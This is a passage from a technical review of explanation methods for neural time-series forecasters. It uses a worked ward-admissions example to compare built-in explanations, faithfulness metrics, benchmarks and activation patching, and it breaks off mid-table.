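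Both sides of the 2019 debate accepted that attention weights often disagree with gradients and removal tests in recurrent models. This disagreement is reason enough not to show staff an attention weight as an input's share of a forecast without further evidence. Whether attention explains a prediction in some looser sense depends on how explanation is defined. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) found attention unsuitable for increasing people's trust and reliance even on tasks where it agrees with feature importance, but trust and reliance are separate from faithfulness.

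### The Temporal Fusion Transformer

*Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (Lim, Arık and colleagues, 2019) presents the best-known forecaster with built-in weights. The model takes static facts such as a shop's location, past series such as sales, and future values known in advance, such as holidays. It has two sets of weights for people to read.

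The first set contains a *variable-selection weight* for each past channel. At each time step, a small network computes these weights from all the past channels, and they add up to 1. Other networks turn each channel's reading into a vector, and the model takes the weighted sum of these vectors. Normalising the vectors keeps their sizes comparable, but later layers may still be much more sensitive to one vector than to another, so a channel with a weight of 0.4 does not necessarily account for 40% of anything in the forecast.

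Static, past and future inputs have separate sets of weights, so a past channel's weight is not comparable with a holiday's. In the electricity data, the customer's identifier was the only static input, so its weight was always 1.000 and would have been even if the forecaster had ignored it.

The second set concerns time. An ordinary transformer runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own values, so the average of their weights does not correspond to any single weighted sum. Lim and colleagues make all the heads share one set of values, so the averaged weights are exactly the ones the layer applies.

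This is an improvement, but the attention weights still do not measure how much each day contributes to the forecast. A recurrent layer processes the sequence before attention does, so the position labelled "Tuesday" also holds information from Monday. The recurrent layer's output also reaches the forecast by a path that bypasses attention, so Wednesday's count could affect the forecast even if Wednesday's attention weight were zero. Lim and colleagues found the recurrent layer critical to accuracy on their traffic, retail and market-volatility data.

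| Number | What it tells staff | What it does not tell them |
|---|---|---|
| Variable-selection weight | How strongly the model weighted a channel against others of the same kind at one time step | Whether the channel raised or lowered the forecast, or by how much |
| Attention weight | How strongly the attention layer weighted one time position | How much that day's own readings mattered, or what reached the forecast by another path |
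| Product of the two | Which cells to examine first with another method | Any cell's share of the forecast |
| Median weight over many forecasts | What the model usually weights most | Why it made this forecast |

The last row matters because Lim and colleagues mainly summarise the weights over whole test sets. In the volatility data, the day of the month had a median weight of 0.635 among the future inputs, but its 10th percentile was 0.069 and its 90th was 0.913, so the median would badly misdescribe many individual forecasts. Month and week of the year were also inputs, and because they overlap, the model may be able to shift weight between them without changing its forecasts much.

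Lim and colleagues measured how far each attention pattern was from the average pattern and found large deviations around periods of high volatility, such as the 2008 financial crisis. A similar measure could alert staff when the attention pattern behind a single forecast, such as today's, is unusual, though it would not explain the forecast.

### Forecasts that are sums of readable parts

Another approach builds the forecast as a sum of parts, each with a size and a sign. The parts can be components of the forecast or contributions from inputs, and the two kinds explain different things.

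N-BEATS, as Tomioka and Yoshimura describe it, stacks layers that predict a trend and a seasonal component. Such a forecaster might split the ward's forecast of 38 into a level of 30 and a trend of 8. Staff could read this easily, but they could not tell from it which days produced the trend. The network may compute each component from the whole window in a complicated way, and the name "trend" describes only the component's shape.

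DLinear splits the input window into a moving average and a remainder, and predicts from each with a linear formula. Every forecast is therefore a weighted sum of past values with known weights, and multiplying each value by its weight gives that value's exact contribution to the forecast, measured from zero. But DLinear has the same limit as a linear surrogate, so it could not reproduce the ward's forecaster.

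### PatchDecomp

Tomioka and Yoshimura's own model, PatchDecomp, keeps attention but restricts what happens before and after it. It works in four steps:

1. Standardise each channel by its mean and spread, and cut it into patches.
2. Encode each patch separately, using only its own values, its position and any static information.
3. Combine the encoded patches with a single attention layer. The weights for a future patch depend on its position and on the encoded past and known future inputs.
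4. Apply only linear operations to the result, and restore the original scale.

Because no layer mixes the patches before attention and everything after it is linear, each patch's term carries through separately to the forecast. The model outputs each patch's weight multiplied by its value, which solves the problem in the first example, where the contributions would be 0, 2 and 6.

However, a patch's contribution is different from the effect of removing it. If the first day is removed from that example, the other two weights grow to 0.4 and 0.6 so that the weights still add up to 1, and the output rises from 8 to 4 + 12 = 16. The first day contributed zero to the sum, but it halved the output by taking weight from the other days. PatchDecomp's sum is exact, but each term depends on the other patches through the weights. The mean and spread used to restore the scale also come from the whole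 window, so a patch can affect the forecast through them in a way that its attention term does not show.

Tomioka and Yoshimura tested PatchDecomp on electricity prices, using a week of hourly data to predict the next day. They set the patch length to 24 hours so that users could interpret patches as "yesterday" or "the same day last week". For one Belgian forecast, the largest contributions came from the previous day's prices and from the expected load and generation for the day ahead. Across five training runs per market, PatchDecomp emphasised roughly the same patches, while the Temporal Fusion Transformer's importance scores sometimes varied considerably. This stability makes the explanations easier to use, though consistent explanations could still lead users to misread the model. PatchDecomp cannot yet show the contributions of static inputs.

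### Concept bottlenecks

Van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema (2024), in *Enforcing Interpretability in Time Series Transformers*, try to give parts of a transformer a known meaning. They divide one internal layer into three components and train one to resemble the output of a simple autoregressive model, which predicts from a weighted sum of past values, and another to resemble the hour of the day. The third has no such target. They also remove the connection that would let information bypass this layer.

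The training objective combines forecast error with the similarity between each component and its concept, measured from 0 to 1. On electricity data, one version scored 0.99 for the hour of the day but only 0.58 for the autoregressive model, while another scored 0.77 and 0.61. A component labelled "autoregressive" may therefore contain much that the simple model does not, a problem called leakage. The free component can also carry information outside the concepts, and in the researchers' example it seemed to capture fast variations such as a second, lower peak in demand.

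The researchers can plot a forecast from each component by setting the others to zero. These plots help show what a component contains, but they need not add up to the full forecast, because later layers combine the components nonlinearly. A more basic objection is that the simple autoregressive model had a lower squared error than any of the transformers on four of the six datasets in their comparison. An organisation that finds the same result on its own data could use the simple model and read its weights.

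### IB-Forecast, stage by stage

IB-Forecast, by Zheng and colleagues, applies a hard mask to limit which parts of the window the forecaster can use. The following example uses hourly data with seven channels and a 96-hour window.

The model normalises each channel by subtracting its mean over the window, μ, and dividing by its standard deviation, σ. It then subtracts a seasonal profile Q, a table of typical values learned during training. For a daily cycle, the table has 24 entries per channel. The deviations D that remain are the differences between this window and the usual pattern at the window's current level and scale.

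The model cuts each channel's deviations into 12-hour patches, for a total of 8 × 7 = 56. A small transformer, the gate network, processes all the patches together and gives each a probability of being open.

The model keeps each patch whose gate has an opening probability above 0.5 and sets every other patch to zero, which stands for "nothing unusual here". The gates are binary because a gate that was 10% open would still let some of the patch through. During training, the model adds noise to the gates and uses a smooth approximation to compute gradients, since a binary switch has no gradient. A penalty keeps the average opening probability close to a budget chosen by the user.

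**Forecast from the open patches.** A final network, f, predicts the future deviations from the masked ones, and the model restores the seasonal profile, scale and level:

$$\hat Y=\sigma\odot\bigl(f(m\odot D)+Q_{\text{future}}\bigr)+\mu$$

Here m is the mask, with 1 for an open patch and 0 for a closed one. At an opening rate of 14%, about eight of the 56 patches are open. The model produces the mask in the same pass as the forecast, with no extra computation.

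Unlike PatchDecomp, IB-Forecast does not show how much an open patch contributed or in which direction. An open gate means that the final network received the patch, but the network may have made little use of it. The probability that the gate opens does not measure the patch's contribution either.

### The accuracy of these forecasters

Zheng and colleagues compared the models on four datasets of electricity-transformer readings and one of weather measurements, at four horizons. The overall mean squared errors on standardised data were:

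| Forecaster | Built-in explanation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| TQNet | None | 0.343 |
| IB-Forecast | Binary mask | 0.344 |
| PatchDecomp | Patch contributions | 0.358 |
| DLinear | Linear weights | 0.407 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | Selection and attention weights | 0.420 |

On these data, building an explanation into the model barely reduced accuracy. The gap between IB-Forecast and TQNet, the best black-box model, is within the variation between training runs. On road traffic data with 862 channels, however, IB-Forecast's error was 9% higher than TQNet's.

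The 0.344 should not be quoted with the paper's claim that the model needs only 14–20% of the observations, because the paper lists different settings for the two sets of experiments, and the main accuracy results appear to use looser gates. In a separate test with tight budgets, squared error was up to 3.5% higher than with the full input. That is still a small increase, but it is the relevant figure for a user who wants a short explanation.

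The Temporal Fusion Transformer came last in the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, but they used a reduced version without static or known future inputs, because their datasets had none. Tomioka and Yoshimura tested the full model on electricity prices, where expected load and generation were available. It had the lowest squared error in three of five markets, and PatchDecomp had the lowest in the other two.

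### Is the mask faithful by construction?

Zheng and colleagues claim that their architecture guarantees faithfulness because only open patches can reach the final network. They state that this guarantee is conditional on the level, scale and seasonal profile, but a reader who sees only the mask could easily miss how much the guarantee does not cover.

The ward's counts for Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday are 20, 22 and 30. With each day as a patch and no seasonal profile, the level is the mean, 24, and Wednesday's deviation is +6. Suppose only Wednesday's gate is open and the final network doubles the deviation it receives. The forecast is then 24 + 12 = 36. If Monday's count had been 14, the level would have been 22, Wednesday's deviation +8 and the forecast 22 + 16 = 38. Six fewer patients on Monday therefore raise the forecast by two, even though Monday's gate is closed in both cases.

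The seasonal profile can matter more than the mask. On one dataset, removing the profile raised the squared error from 0.388 to 0.428, while opening every gate lowered it only to 0.380. An explanation of an IB-Forecast prediction should therefore show the level, scale and profile alongside the open patches.

A second gap remains even when all three stay fixed. The gate network also reads the deviations in closed patches, so a closed patch can influence which other patches open. Suppose the model forecasts heart rate and temperature. The final network handles each channel separately, so temperature deviations never enter its calculation for heart rate. But a fever could cause the gate network to open last night's heart-rate patches, which would change the heart-rate forecast. The mask would highlight those patches without showing that the fever opened them. For datasets with many channels,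 the gate network also reads each channel separately, so a closed patch can influence only other patches in its own channel.

The mathematical claim holds because Zheng and colleagues define the explanation as the mask together with the selected values, and the forecast depends only on these and the disclosed context. Their stronger claim, that the architecture prevents every excluded patch from influencing the forecast, does not follow, because the pattern of open gates can itself carry information from the excluded patches.

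Anyone with access to the model can test whether a closed patch still influences the forecast. Reversing the order of the values within a closed patch leaves the channel's mean and standard deviation unchanged, so if the forecast changes when the whole model runs again, the patch must have influenced it through the gates. A stricter design could set each gate from its own patch alone. Changing a closed patch would then have no effect as long as the patch stayed closed and the channel's mean and standard deviation stayed the same. However, the gate network could no longer compare patches when choosing which to open, and accuracy might suffer.

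## Measuring whether an explanation reflects the computation

Reordering the values in a closed patch tests one claim about one kind of forecaster. Most explanations amount to a broader claim, that some inputs affected the forecast more than others. Researchers usually test this claim by replacing some inputs with a fill value and rerunning the forecaster. The resulting score depends on the explanation, the fill value and the forecaster, so it can be poor for a correct explanation or good for a useless one.

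### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Suppose an explanation ranks the inputs and a tester picks the k highest. Comprehensiveness is how far the forecast moves when the tester removes those inputs, and sufficiency is how far it moves when the tester keeps only those. Zheng and colleagues, who take both measures from ERASER, a 2020 benchmark for language models, divide each by the effect of removing everything:

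$$\mathrm{comp}_k=\frac{d\bigl(f(x),f(x_{\setminus k})\bigr)}{d\bigl(f(x),f(x_{\varnothing})\bigr)}\qquad\mathrm{suff}_k=\frac{d\bigl(f(x),f(x_{k})\bigr)}{d\bigl(f(x),f(x_{\varnothing})\bigr)}$$

Here $d$ is a distance between two forecasts. Replacing the top $k$ inputs with fill values gives $x_{\setminus k}$, replacing all the other inputs gives $x_k$, and replacing every input gives $x_{\varnothing}$. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, so the overall score is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency.

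For the ward, every attribution method so far ranks Wednesday highest when the fill value is 24 or 0. With k = 1 and the absolute difference as the distance, the test gives:

| | Fill value 24 | Fill value 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast without Wednesday | 26 | 0 |
| Forecast with only Wednesday | 36 | 60 |
| Forecast with everything removed | 24 | 0 |
| Comprehensiveness | 12/14 = 0.86 | 38/38 = 1.00 |
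| Sufficiency | 2/14 = 0.14 | 22/38 = 0.58 |
| Score | 0.71 | 0.42 |

The explanation is the same in both columns, but the score falls from 0.71 to 0.42. Using squared differences as the distance raises the 0.42 to 0.66 but leaves the 0.71 unchanged. A score therefore means little on its own, though comparisons between explanations can be more robust. An explanation that put Tuesday first would score −0.71 or −0.42, depending on the fill value, and one that put Monday first would score −1 with either, so both fill values rank the three explanations in the same order.

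The choice of k can make the test meaningless. With k = 3, every ranking of the ward's days scores 1, even one with Monday at the top, because the test removes or keeps the whole window. Zheng and colleagues found the same problem when they trained IB-Forecast without the penalty that limits how many patches the mask opens. The mask opened every patch and got a perfect score of 1.000, which they call vacuous.

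Deletion and insertion tests do not require choosing a single k. A deletion test removes inputs one after another, starting with the highest-ranked, and records how far the forecast has moved at each stage. An insertion test starts from fill values and restores the inputs in the same order. In *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, Kechyn (2026) applied both tests to a convolutional network trained on 174,685 series of grocery sales, and compared the ranked order with a random one on 30 randomly chosen series. The ranked order did better by an average of 0.22 in the deletion test and 0.27 in the insertion test, and both differences were statistically significant.

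The differences varied a lot between series, with standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.44. If they followed a normal distribution, the random order would do better on about 18% of series in the deletion test and 27% in the insertion test. A good average therefore does not show that the explanation of a particular forecast is faithful, and Kechyn warns against reading the result that way.

It is also unclear which explanation passed the tests. The paper proposes a method that restores whole groups of inputs, such as the promotion channel, in a fixed order. But the tests require a ranking of individual inputs, and the description suggests that a SHAP estimator supplied it. If so, the result supports SHAP's ranking more than the proposed method.

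### Windows unlike the training data

With a fill value of 0, the sufficiency test runs the forecaster on the window 0, 0, 30, which represents an empty ward that admits 30 patients in a day. As with occlusion, a neural network's output on such an out-of-distribution window may mean little, so the score might reflect the strange window more than the explanation's quality. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) report that a standard removal score sometimes rated random explanations above ones that matched the known answer.

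*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a stated set of changes to the model's input or internal state. An attribution is faithful if it predicts the effects of those changes within a stated tolerance, and if the model's training covered changes of that kind.

Under the first condition, an attribution's faithfulness depends on the chosen changes, so the same attribution can be faithful for some removals but not others. With fill value 0, occlusion gives Wednesday 38 and Tuesday −22, which match the effects of removing each day alone. These scores add up to 16, but removing both days lowers the forecast by 38. The Shapley values, 49 and −11, add up to the correct drop but overstate the effect of removing Wednesday alone.

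Many removal tests fail the condition on training because many forecasters have never been trained on windows with gaps. Testers can address this with ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They remove the inputs that an explanation method ranks highest in every training example, train a new model on the altered examples and measure how much accuracy drops.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues describe two drawbacks of ROAR. Each explanation method needs its own retrained model, which takes a lot of computation, and the pattern of removed inputs can reveal the answer. For example, if a method marks Tuesday only in weeks when the count rose, the retrained model can predict the rise from the fact that Tuesday is missing.

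Another problem is that the new model can learn to use substitutes for the removed inputs. Without Wednesday counts, a retrained ward forecaster would learn to predict from Monday and Tuesday, and might lose little accuracy. A small loss would show that neighbouring days carry similar information, but the original forecaster would still have relied on Wednesday.

*F-Fidelity* replaces the separate retraining with one round of fine-tuning on randomly masked examples, so the fine-tuning does not depend on any explanation method. The test then removes only a random part of the top-ranked inputs, and never a larger share of the window than the fine-tuning masked. If the limit is 10% of the 144-number hospital window, the test can remove up to 14 numbers at a time. For an explanation that highlights 40 numbers, it would remove a random 14 of them, then repeat with other random choices.

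To check their measure, the researchers added increasing amounts of random error to existing explanation methods, so that they knew the correct order from best to worst. Their measure recovered this order better than earlier measures on images, text and time series.

The limit on removals weakens the sufficiency part of the test, because removing 14 of the other 104 numbers is very different from keeping only the 40. The fine-tuned model also differs from the one in use. It has learned to handle missing inputs, so it may rely on more inputs than the original does.

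Both ROAR and F-Fidelity measure whether a classifier still gives the right label. Jang and colleagues object to using correct answers this way because it shifts the explanation from the model to the data. Suppose the ward's actual count on Thursday is 31, so the forecast of 38 is seven too high. Replacing Wednesday's count with 24 lowers the forecast to 26, which is only five too low. Judged by accuracy, the most important input would look harmful or irrelevant, even though replacing it moved the forecast by 12 patients. A test of faithfulness should compare the new forecast with the old one rather than with the outcome.

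### Contributions that cancel out

Removing several inputs at once can hide their separate effects. Suppose that planned admissions add six patients to a forecast, planned discharges subtract six, and emergency admissions add one. An explanation that correctly ranks the two planned inputs highest has a comprehensiveness of zero at k = 2, because removing both leaves the forecast unchanged. An explanation that ranks emergency admissions first and an unused input second scores higher, because removing those two changes the forecast by one patient.

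Jang and colleagues found this effect in a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They computed integrated gradients and removed the 10% of points with the largest absolute scores, which left 97.4% of the predictions unchanged. When they sorted by signed scores instead, so that the points removed together mostly pushed in the same direction, only 85.5% stayed unchanged. The 85.5% figure was the best result in that comparison, although both figures came from the same attribution scores.

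They propose removing the points one at a time and adding up the size of every change. Their cumulative prediction difference is

$$\mathrm{CPD}(x)=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\bigl\|F(x_k^{\uparrow})-F(x_{k+1}^{\uparrow})\bigr\|_1$$

where F gives the model's predicted probabilities and $x_k^{\uparrow}$ is the window without the k points with the largest absolute scores. In the example with admissions, the correct explanation now gets 6 + 6 = 12 and the wrong one gets 1. A companion measure, cumulative prediction preservation, removes the lowest-ranked points first, and a good explanation keeps it small.

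Changing the metric changed the ranking of the methods, so someone choosing a method from this comparison would have to choose a metric first. Among 14 methods tested on the intensive-care data, a mask method called ContraLSP had the second-highest comprehensiveness but the lowest CPD. ExtremalMask had the highest comprehensiveness, 0.234 compared with 0.004 for TIMING, but its CPD was 0.204, compared with 0.366 for TIMING.

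CPD can also give the wrong ranking a higher score. In the ward with fill value 0, removing Wednesday first lowers the forecast from 38 to 0 patients, and removing Tuesday then changes nothing, for a total of 38. Removing Tuesday first raises the forecast from 38 to 60, and removing Wednesday then lowers it to 0, for a total of 22 + 60 = 82. The ranking with Tuesday on top scores higher because the sum counts both the rise to 60 and the fall from it. With fill value 24, both orders total 14, so CPD does not distinguish between them.

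Jang and colleagues themselves warn that alternating positive and negative points can inflate the measure, and say that testers should not use the signs to order the points. In the ward example, an ordinary ranking and an unrealistic fill value cause the inflation.

### The matched-budget comparison

In their comparison, Zheng and colleagues apply comprehensiveness and sufficiency to forecasters, with three corrections to the usual test. The comparison covers 1,024 test windows and three datasets: hourly (ETTh1) and 15-minute (ETTm1) readings from electricity transformers, and weather measurements.

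They set k for each window to the number of patches that IB-Forecast's own mask opened, so no explanation could score better by covering more of the window. They normalised the altered windows with the original mean and standard deviation. Otherwise, replacing the ward's Wednesday count with 0 would lower the mean from 24 to 14, and Monday would go from four below the mean to six above it. To keep the altered windows close to the training data, they replaced removed values with either the seasonal pattern at the window's current level or the window's mean.

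| Explanation | Forecaster explained | ETTh1 | ETTm1 | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IB-Forecast's mask | IB-Forecast | 0.950 | 0.923 | 0.848 |
| Occlusion | IB-Forecast | 0.820 | 0.637 | 0.703 |
| TIMING | IB-Forecast | 0.660 | 0.555 | 0.771 |
| Integrated gradients | IB-Forecast | 0.567 | 0.547 | 0.768 |
| Dynamask | IB-Forecast | 0.310 | 0.216 | 0.389 |
| Random ranking | IB-Forecast | −0.682 | −0.547 | −0.591 |
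| DLinear's exact contributions | DLinear | 0.387 | 0.521 | 0.838 |
| PatchDecomp's contributions | PatchDecomp | −0.211 | −0.165 | 0.408 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer's weights | Temporal Fusion Transformer | −1.478 | −0.347 | 0.420 |

IB-Forecast's mask has the highest score on all three datasets. But all the post-hoc methods were tested on IB-Forecast, a model trained to forecast using 14% to 20% of its patches and to identify those patches in its mask. This gave the mask an advantage that no method would have on an ordinary transformer, and the table does not show how well occlusion or integrated gradients would explain one.

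The test also put some methods at a disadvantage. IB-Forecast's binary gates pass no gradient, so Zheng and colleagues computed the gradient methods and Dynamask on a softened version of the model. Occlusion ran on the model with binary gates, which may partly explain its lead on the two transformer datasets. They take Dynamask's low scores as a sign that searching for a separate mask for each window cannot recover what IB-Forecast learned in training, but the softened gates could also be the cause. They favoured TIMING by reporting the best of three settings for each dataset. With its default settings, TIMING scored 0.404 on ETTh1, well below integrated gradients.

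The clearest reason for caution about the metric is that DLinear's contributions are exact but score only 0.387 on ETTh1. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to influence being spread across the whole window. As an extreme example, suppose a forecaster averages ten daily patient counts, all of them 30, and the fill value is 20. Each day contributes exactly one patient to the difference of ten. With k = 2, removing two days lowers the forecast to 28 and keeping only two lowers it to 22. Comprehensiveness is therefore 0.2, sufficiency is 0.8 and the score is −0.6, the highest that any explanation of this forecaster could get.

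The metric therefore measures how heavily a forecaster relies on a few inputs as well as how faithful the explanation is. Its scores can be used to compare explanations of the same forecaster, but not explanations of different forecasters, such as DLinear's contributions and IB-Forecast's mask.

The Temporal Fusion Transformer's negative scores are also hard to interpret. On ETTh1 its sufficiency was 2.276, meaning that keeping only its top-ranked inputs moved the forecast more than twice as far as removing every input. Its weights may have ranked the wrong inputs highest, or the model may have behaved erratically on mostly blank windows, which were absent from its training. Testing a random ranking on the same model would have helped distinguish these explanations, but the comparison includes a random ranking only for IB-Forecast.

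Even IB-Forecast's own mask is not perfectly sufficient, with a sufficiency of 0.069 on ETTh1. With the level and scale held fixed, setting the closed patches to their usual pattern should change nothing as long as the same gates stay open. Some gates therefore probably changed, which would fit the earlier description of how closed patches influence which patches are left open.

### Planted signals

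Researchers can avoid some of these problems by generating data so that they know which inputs carry the signal. Ismail and colleagues did this in 2020 with 70 synthetic datasets of 50 channels and 50 time steps. They filled each window with random series, then added a constant to certain cells for one class and subtracted it for the other. They trained an LSTM, an LSTM with attention over its inputs, a temporal convolutional network and a transformer as classifiers. They reported results only for models with accuracy above 95%.

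The evaluation used precision, the share of highlighted cells that carried the signal, and recall, the share of signal cells that the explanation highlighted. Both measures gave more weight to cells with higher scores. Removed cells were replaced with new draws from the process that generated the series, so the altered windows stayed realistic.

Architecture affected precision and recall more than explanation method did. Most maps marked the right time steps but included nearly every channel, so recall across channels was high and precision was low. Temporal saliency rescaling addresses this problem.

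The benchmark also produced evidence against removal tests. The methods that such a test would favour, because removing their top-ranked cells reduced accuracy the most, had the lowest precision and recall in most cases.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because they cover classifiers and general-purpose explanation methods, and the benchmark predates Dynamask, WinIT and TIMING. Zheng and colleagues built a more recent benchmark for forecasters, with windows of 96 steps and four channels. In its simplest version, a six-step bump determines how the future departs from the usual cycle. They report the chance that a cell with the signal ranks above one without it; guessing would give 0.5. IB-Forecast's mask reached 0.912, PatchDecomp's contributions 0.900, occlusion 0.891 and the Temporal Fusion Transformer's weights 0.549.

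The main objection to such benchmarks is that a model may not use the planted signal. In some of the datasets by Ismail and colleagues, more than 35% of the 2,500 cells carried the signal, and a network could reach high accuracy from a fraction of those. A faithful explanation would then highlight only the cells that the network used, so its recall would be low. Jang and colleagues raise the same objection, and their results show that the two kinds of test can rank methods differently. On the Switch-Feature dataset, ExtremalMask recovered the planted cells better than TIMING, with a recall of 0.745 against 0.434, but TIMING had the higher CPD.

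A second version of the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues illustrates the objection. They added a noisy copy of the bump elsewhere in the same channel and counted the copy as irrelevant. PatchDecomp's score fell from 0.900 to 0.815, and the researchers attribute this to PatchDecomp using the copy to make its forecasts. If so, the score fell because the explanation faithfully highlighted the copy.

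IB-Forecast reached 0.878 on this version, but only with a strong penalty on the information that passes through the mask. With a weaker penalty, the result fell to between 0.09 and 0.36 because the model used the copy instead of the original. The experiments on real data use the weaker penalty by default. Their forecasts do depend on the patches the masks show, so the weaker penalty doesn't make the masks unfaithful, but those patches may only be correlated with the ones that matter.

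### Randomisation and stability checks

Some explanations hardly depend on the model. A method that always highlights the day furthest from the window's average would choose Wednesday for the ward whichever forecaster it was explaining. A randomisation check detects such methods by replacing the forecaster's learned weights with random numbers and computing the explanation again. If the explanation hardly changes, it did not reflect what the forecaster had learned. Ismail and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues that runs this check and also randomises the labels, which for a forecaster would mean training on windows paired with the wrong futures.

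Passing the weight-randomisation check is not strong evidence that an explanation is faithful, because an explanation can change with the weights and still be wrong. Failures need careful interpretation with sequence models. A recurrent network updates its summary one step at a time, so it may respond most to the newest values even with random weights. An explanation that highlights recent days before and after randomisation may therefore be describing the architecture correctly.

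Stability checks repeat an explanation after changing something that should have little effect on it. The simplest check changes only the random seed. Kechyn repeated the grocery tests with five different random samples of background data, and the average advantage in the deletion test stayed between 0.216 and 0.263. The average was stable, but the explanations of individual series may still have varied.

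Another version of the test changes the input window slightly. Ismail and colleagues cite an attack by Ghorbani and colleagues that changes an explanation without changing the prediction. If a tiny change in a patient's heart rate moved the highlighted hours from last night to yesterday morning while the predicted risk stayed at 60%, staff would have good reason to doubt both explanations.

But an explanation should change when the forecaster's behaviour does. With counts of 20, 22 and 23, the ward's gradients are 2 for Wednesday and −1 for Tuesday. With 21 patients on Wednesday, they are 1 and 0, because there is no rise to add. A difference of two patients changes both gradients, and both explanations are correct. An explanation that always credited the newest day would pass any stability check but miss Tuesday's effect. *NVExplain* therefore treats stability and faithfulness as complementary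 and reports them separately.

### When methods disagree

Agreement between methods on the same forecast does not confirm their explanations. For the ward with fill value 24, occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients agree, but they would agree just as well if 24 were a poor choice. With fill value 0, they give Wednesday contributions of 38, 49 and 60. None of these values is wrong, because the methods define a contribution differently.

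Methods can disagree even about whether a model uses an input. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) tested them on three models that read only an older value, a, and a newer value, b:

- Model 1 computes βb, so it ignores the older value.
- Model 2 computes βb + γa, so it uses both.
- Model 3 computes βb + γ(b − δa), on data where b always equals δa. The bracket is then always zero, and the forecasts are the same as Model 1's.

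The methods gave the older value these average scores:

| Method | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |

ShapTime and WinIT both make errors under any definition of faithfulness. ShapTime, another adaptation of Shapley values to time series, assigns importance to the older value in Model 1, which never uses it. WinIT assigns no importance to the older value in Model 2, which does use it.

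Model 3 is more debatable. The paper counts any score above zero as an error, because Models 1 and 3 make the same forecasts on all realistic data. But someone responsible for the forecaster might prefer the non-zero score, because if a broken sensor disturbed the usual relation between the two values, Model 3's forecast would change in a way that Model 1's would not. Chen and colleagues described this choice between changing an input alone and preserving how inputs usually vary together.

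The paper uses these cases to argue that methods which give each input a single score confuse direct effects with indirect ones. For example, Monday gets credit in the ward when a method lets the other days vary as they usually do. The paper proposes a table of direct effects only, with an entry for every input series, past step and forecast series. It acknowledges that no method yet fills in such a table correctly in general.

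KernelSHAP correctly scored 0.00 on Model 1 because, by default, it changes a value without adjusting the others to match. The argument is therefore weaker than suggested by the paper's theorem, under which SHAP fails in such a case whether or not it lets the other inputs vary.

The argument also concerns global explanations, which describe a model's behaviour across many windows. For one forecast, all three ward counts are already in the window, so changing Monday's count alone cannot change Wednesday's. The formula does not include the influence that Monday has on Wednesday on the ward. Even for one forecast, though, a single score per day omits the fact that Tuesday's count lowers the forecast only when Wednesday's is higher.

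An input to a neural network can affect the forecast through intermediate quantities. In IB-Forecast, for example, a fever could act by opening the gates for heart rate. Tests that compare only windows and forecasts can detect that the fever mattered, but they cannot show which intermediate quantities it acted through.

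## Looking inside the forecaster: interventions on its internal states

Anyone with a copy of a network can record the numbers it computes between input and output, and change them partway through a run. This kind of work is called mechanistic interpretability. Researchers developed it mostly on language models and have recently begun to apply it to time-series models.

### Two routes to the same forecast

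Suppose two other forecasters for the ward read the past eight days of patient counts. The count was 26 last Wednesday, 34 last Thursday and 30 this Wednesday. The copying forecaster starts from last Thursday's 34 and adds 4, because this Wednesday's count was 4 higher than last Wednesday's. The extrapolating forecaster starts from this Wednesday's 30 and adds 8, which was last week's rise from Wednesday to Thursday. Both forecast 38 patients for this Thursday.

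Both forecasters compute last Thursday's count plus this Wednesday's minus last Wednesday's, so gradients and small counterfactual changes to the counts will not distinguish them.

The difference can still affect the forecast. Suppose each forecaster limits its correction to ten patients in either direction to guard against recording errors. Neither limit takes effect near the current window. But if this Wednesday's count had been 14, the copying forecaster would have predicted 34 − 10 = 24 and the extrapolating one 14 + 8 = 22. A tester might find this by trying enough unusual windows, but someone who could read the correction would see the difference at once, because it is 4 in one forecaster and 8 in the other.

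### Activation patching

An activation is a number that a network computes on the way to its output. Activation patching copies activations from a run on one window into a run on another and records how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list several other names for it, including causal tracing and interchange intervention. For a transformer that forecasts a time series, it works as follows:

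1. Choose two windows of equal length that give different forecasts but are otherwise as similar as possible. One is the donor and the other the recipient.
2. Run the forecaster on the donor and store the activations at one place, such as the output of one attention head at the patch that covers Wednesday.
3. Run the forecaster on the recipient. At the same place, overwrite its activations with the stored ones and let the later layers finish.
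4. Compare the result with the recipient's original forecast, then repeat for other places.

In the ward example, the donor is the window above, and the recipient is the same window with 26 patients last Thursday instead of 34. Both forecasters predict 30 for the recipient, but copying the correction from the donor run into the recipient run distinguishes them. In the copying forecaster, the correction is 4 in both runs, so the forecast stays at 30. In the extrapolating forecaster, the correction is 8 in the donor run and 0 in the recipient run, so the forecast rises to 38.

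Patching can restore a component's activations from a donor to test whether the component is enough to recover a forecast, or disrupt them to test whether the forecast needs the component. These tests apply the ideas behind sufficiency and comprehensiveness to internal states instead of inputs.

Many time-series forecasters rescale each window by its own mean and spread, which complicates patching. An activation might stand for "one standard deviation above normal", which could be three patients in the donor window and eight in the recipient, and the forecaster converts its output back using the recipient's scale. A patched run also mixes two windows, so it may put the later layers in a state that no real window produces. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review, cites work that questions how reliably such methods locate the parts of a model that produce a behaviour.

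### Patching a time-series classifier

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-based Time Series Classification* (Kalnāre, Kitharidis and colleagues, 2025) patches a model that identifies which of nine speakers pronounced a Japanese vowel. Each recording has 12 channels and 25 time steps. The model has three transformer layers with eight attention heads each. It misclassified nine of 370 test recordings, an accuracy of 97.57%.

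They took two of these errors as recipients. In each case the donor was a recording of the same speaker that the model had classified correctly with near certainty. The model had given the true speaker a probability of 0.107 in the first error and 0.185 in the second. Patching raised these probabilities by the following amounts:

| Activations copied from the donor | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
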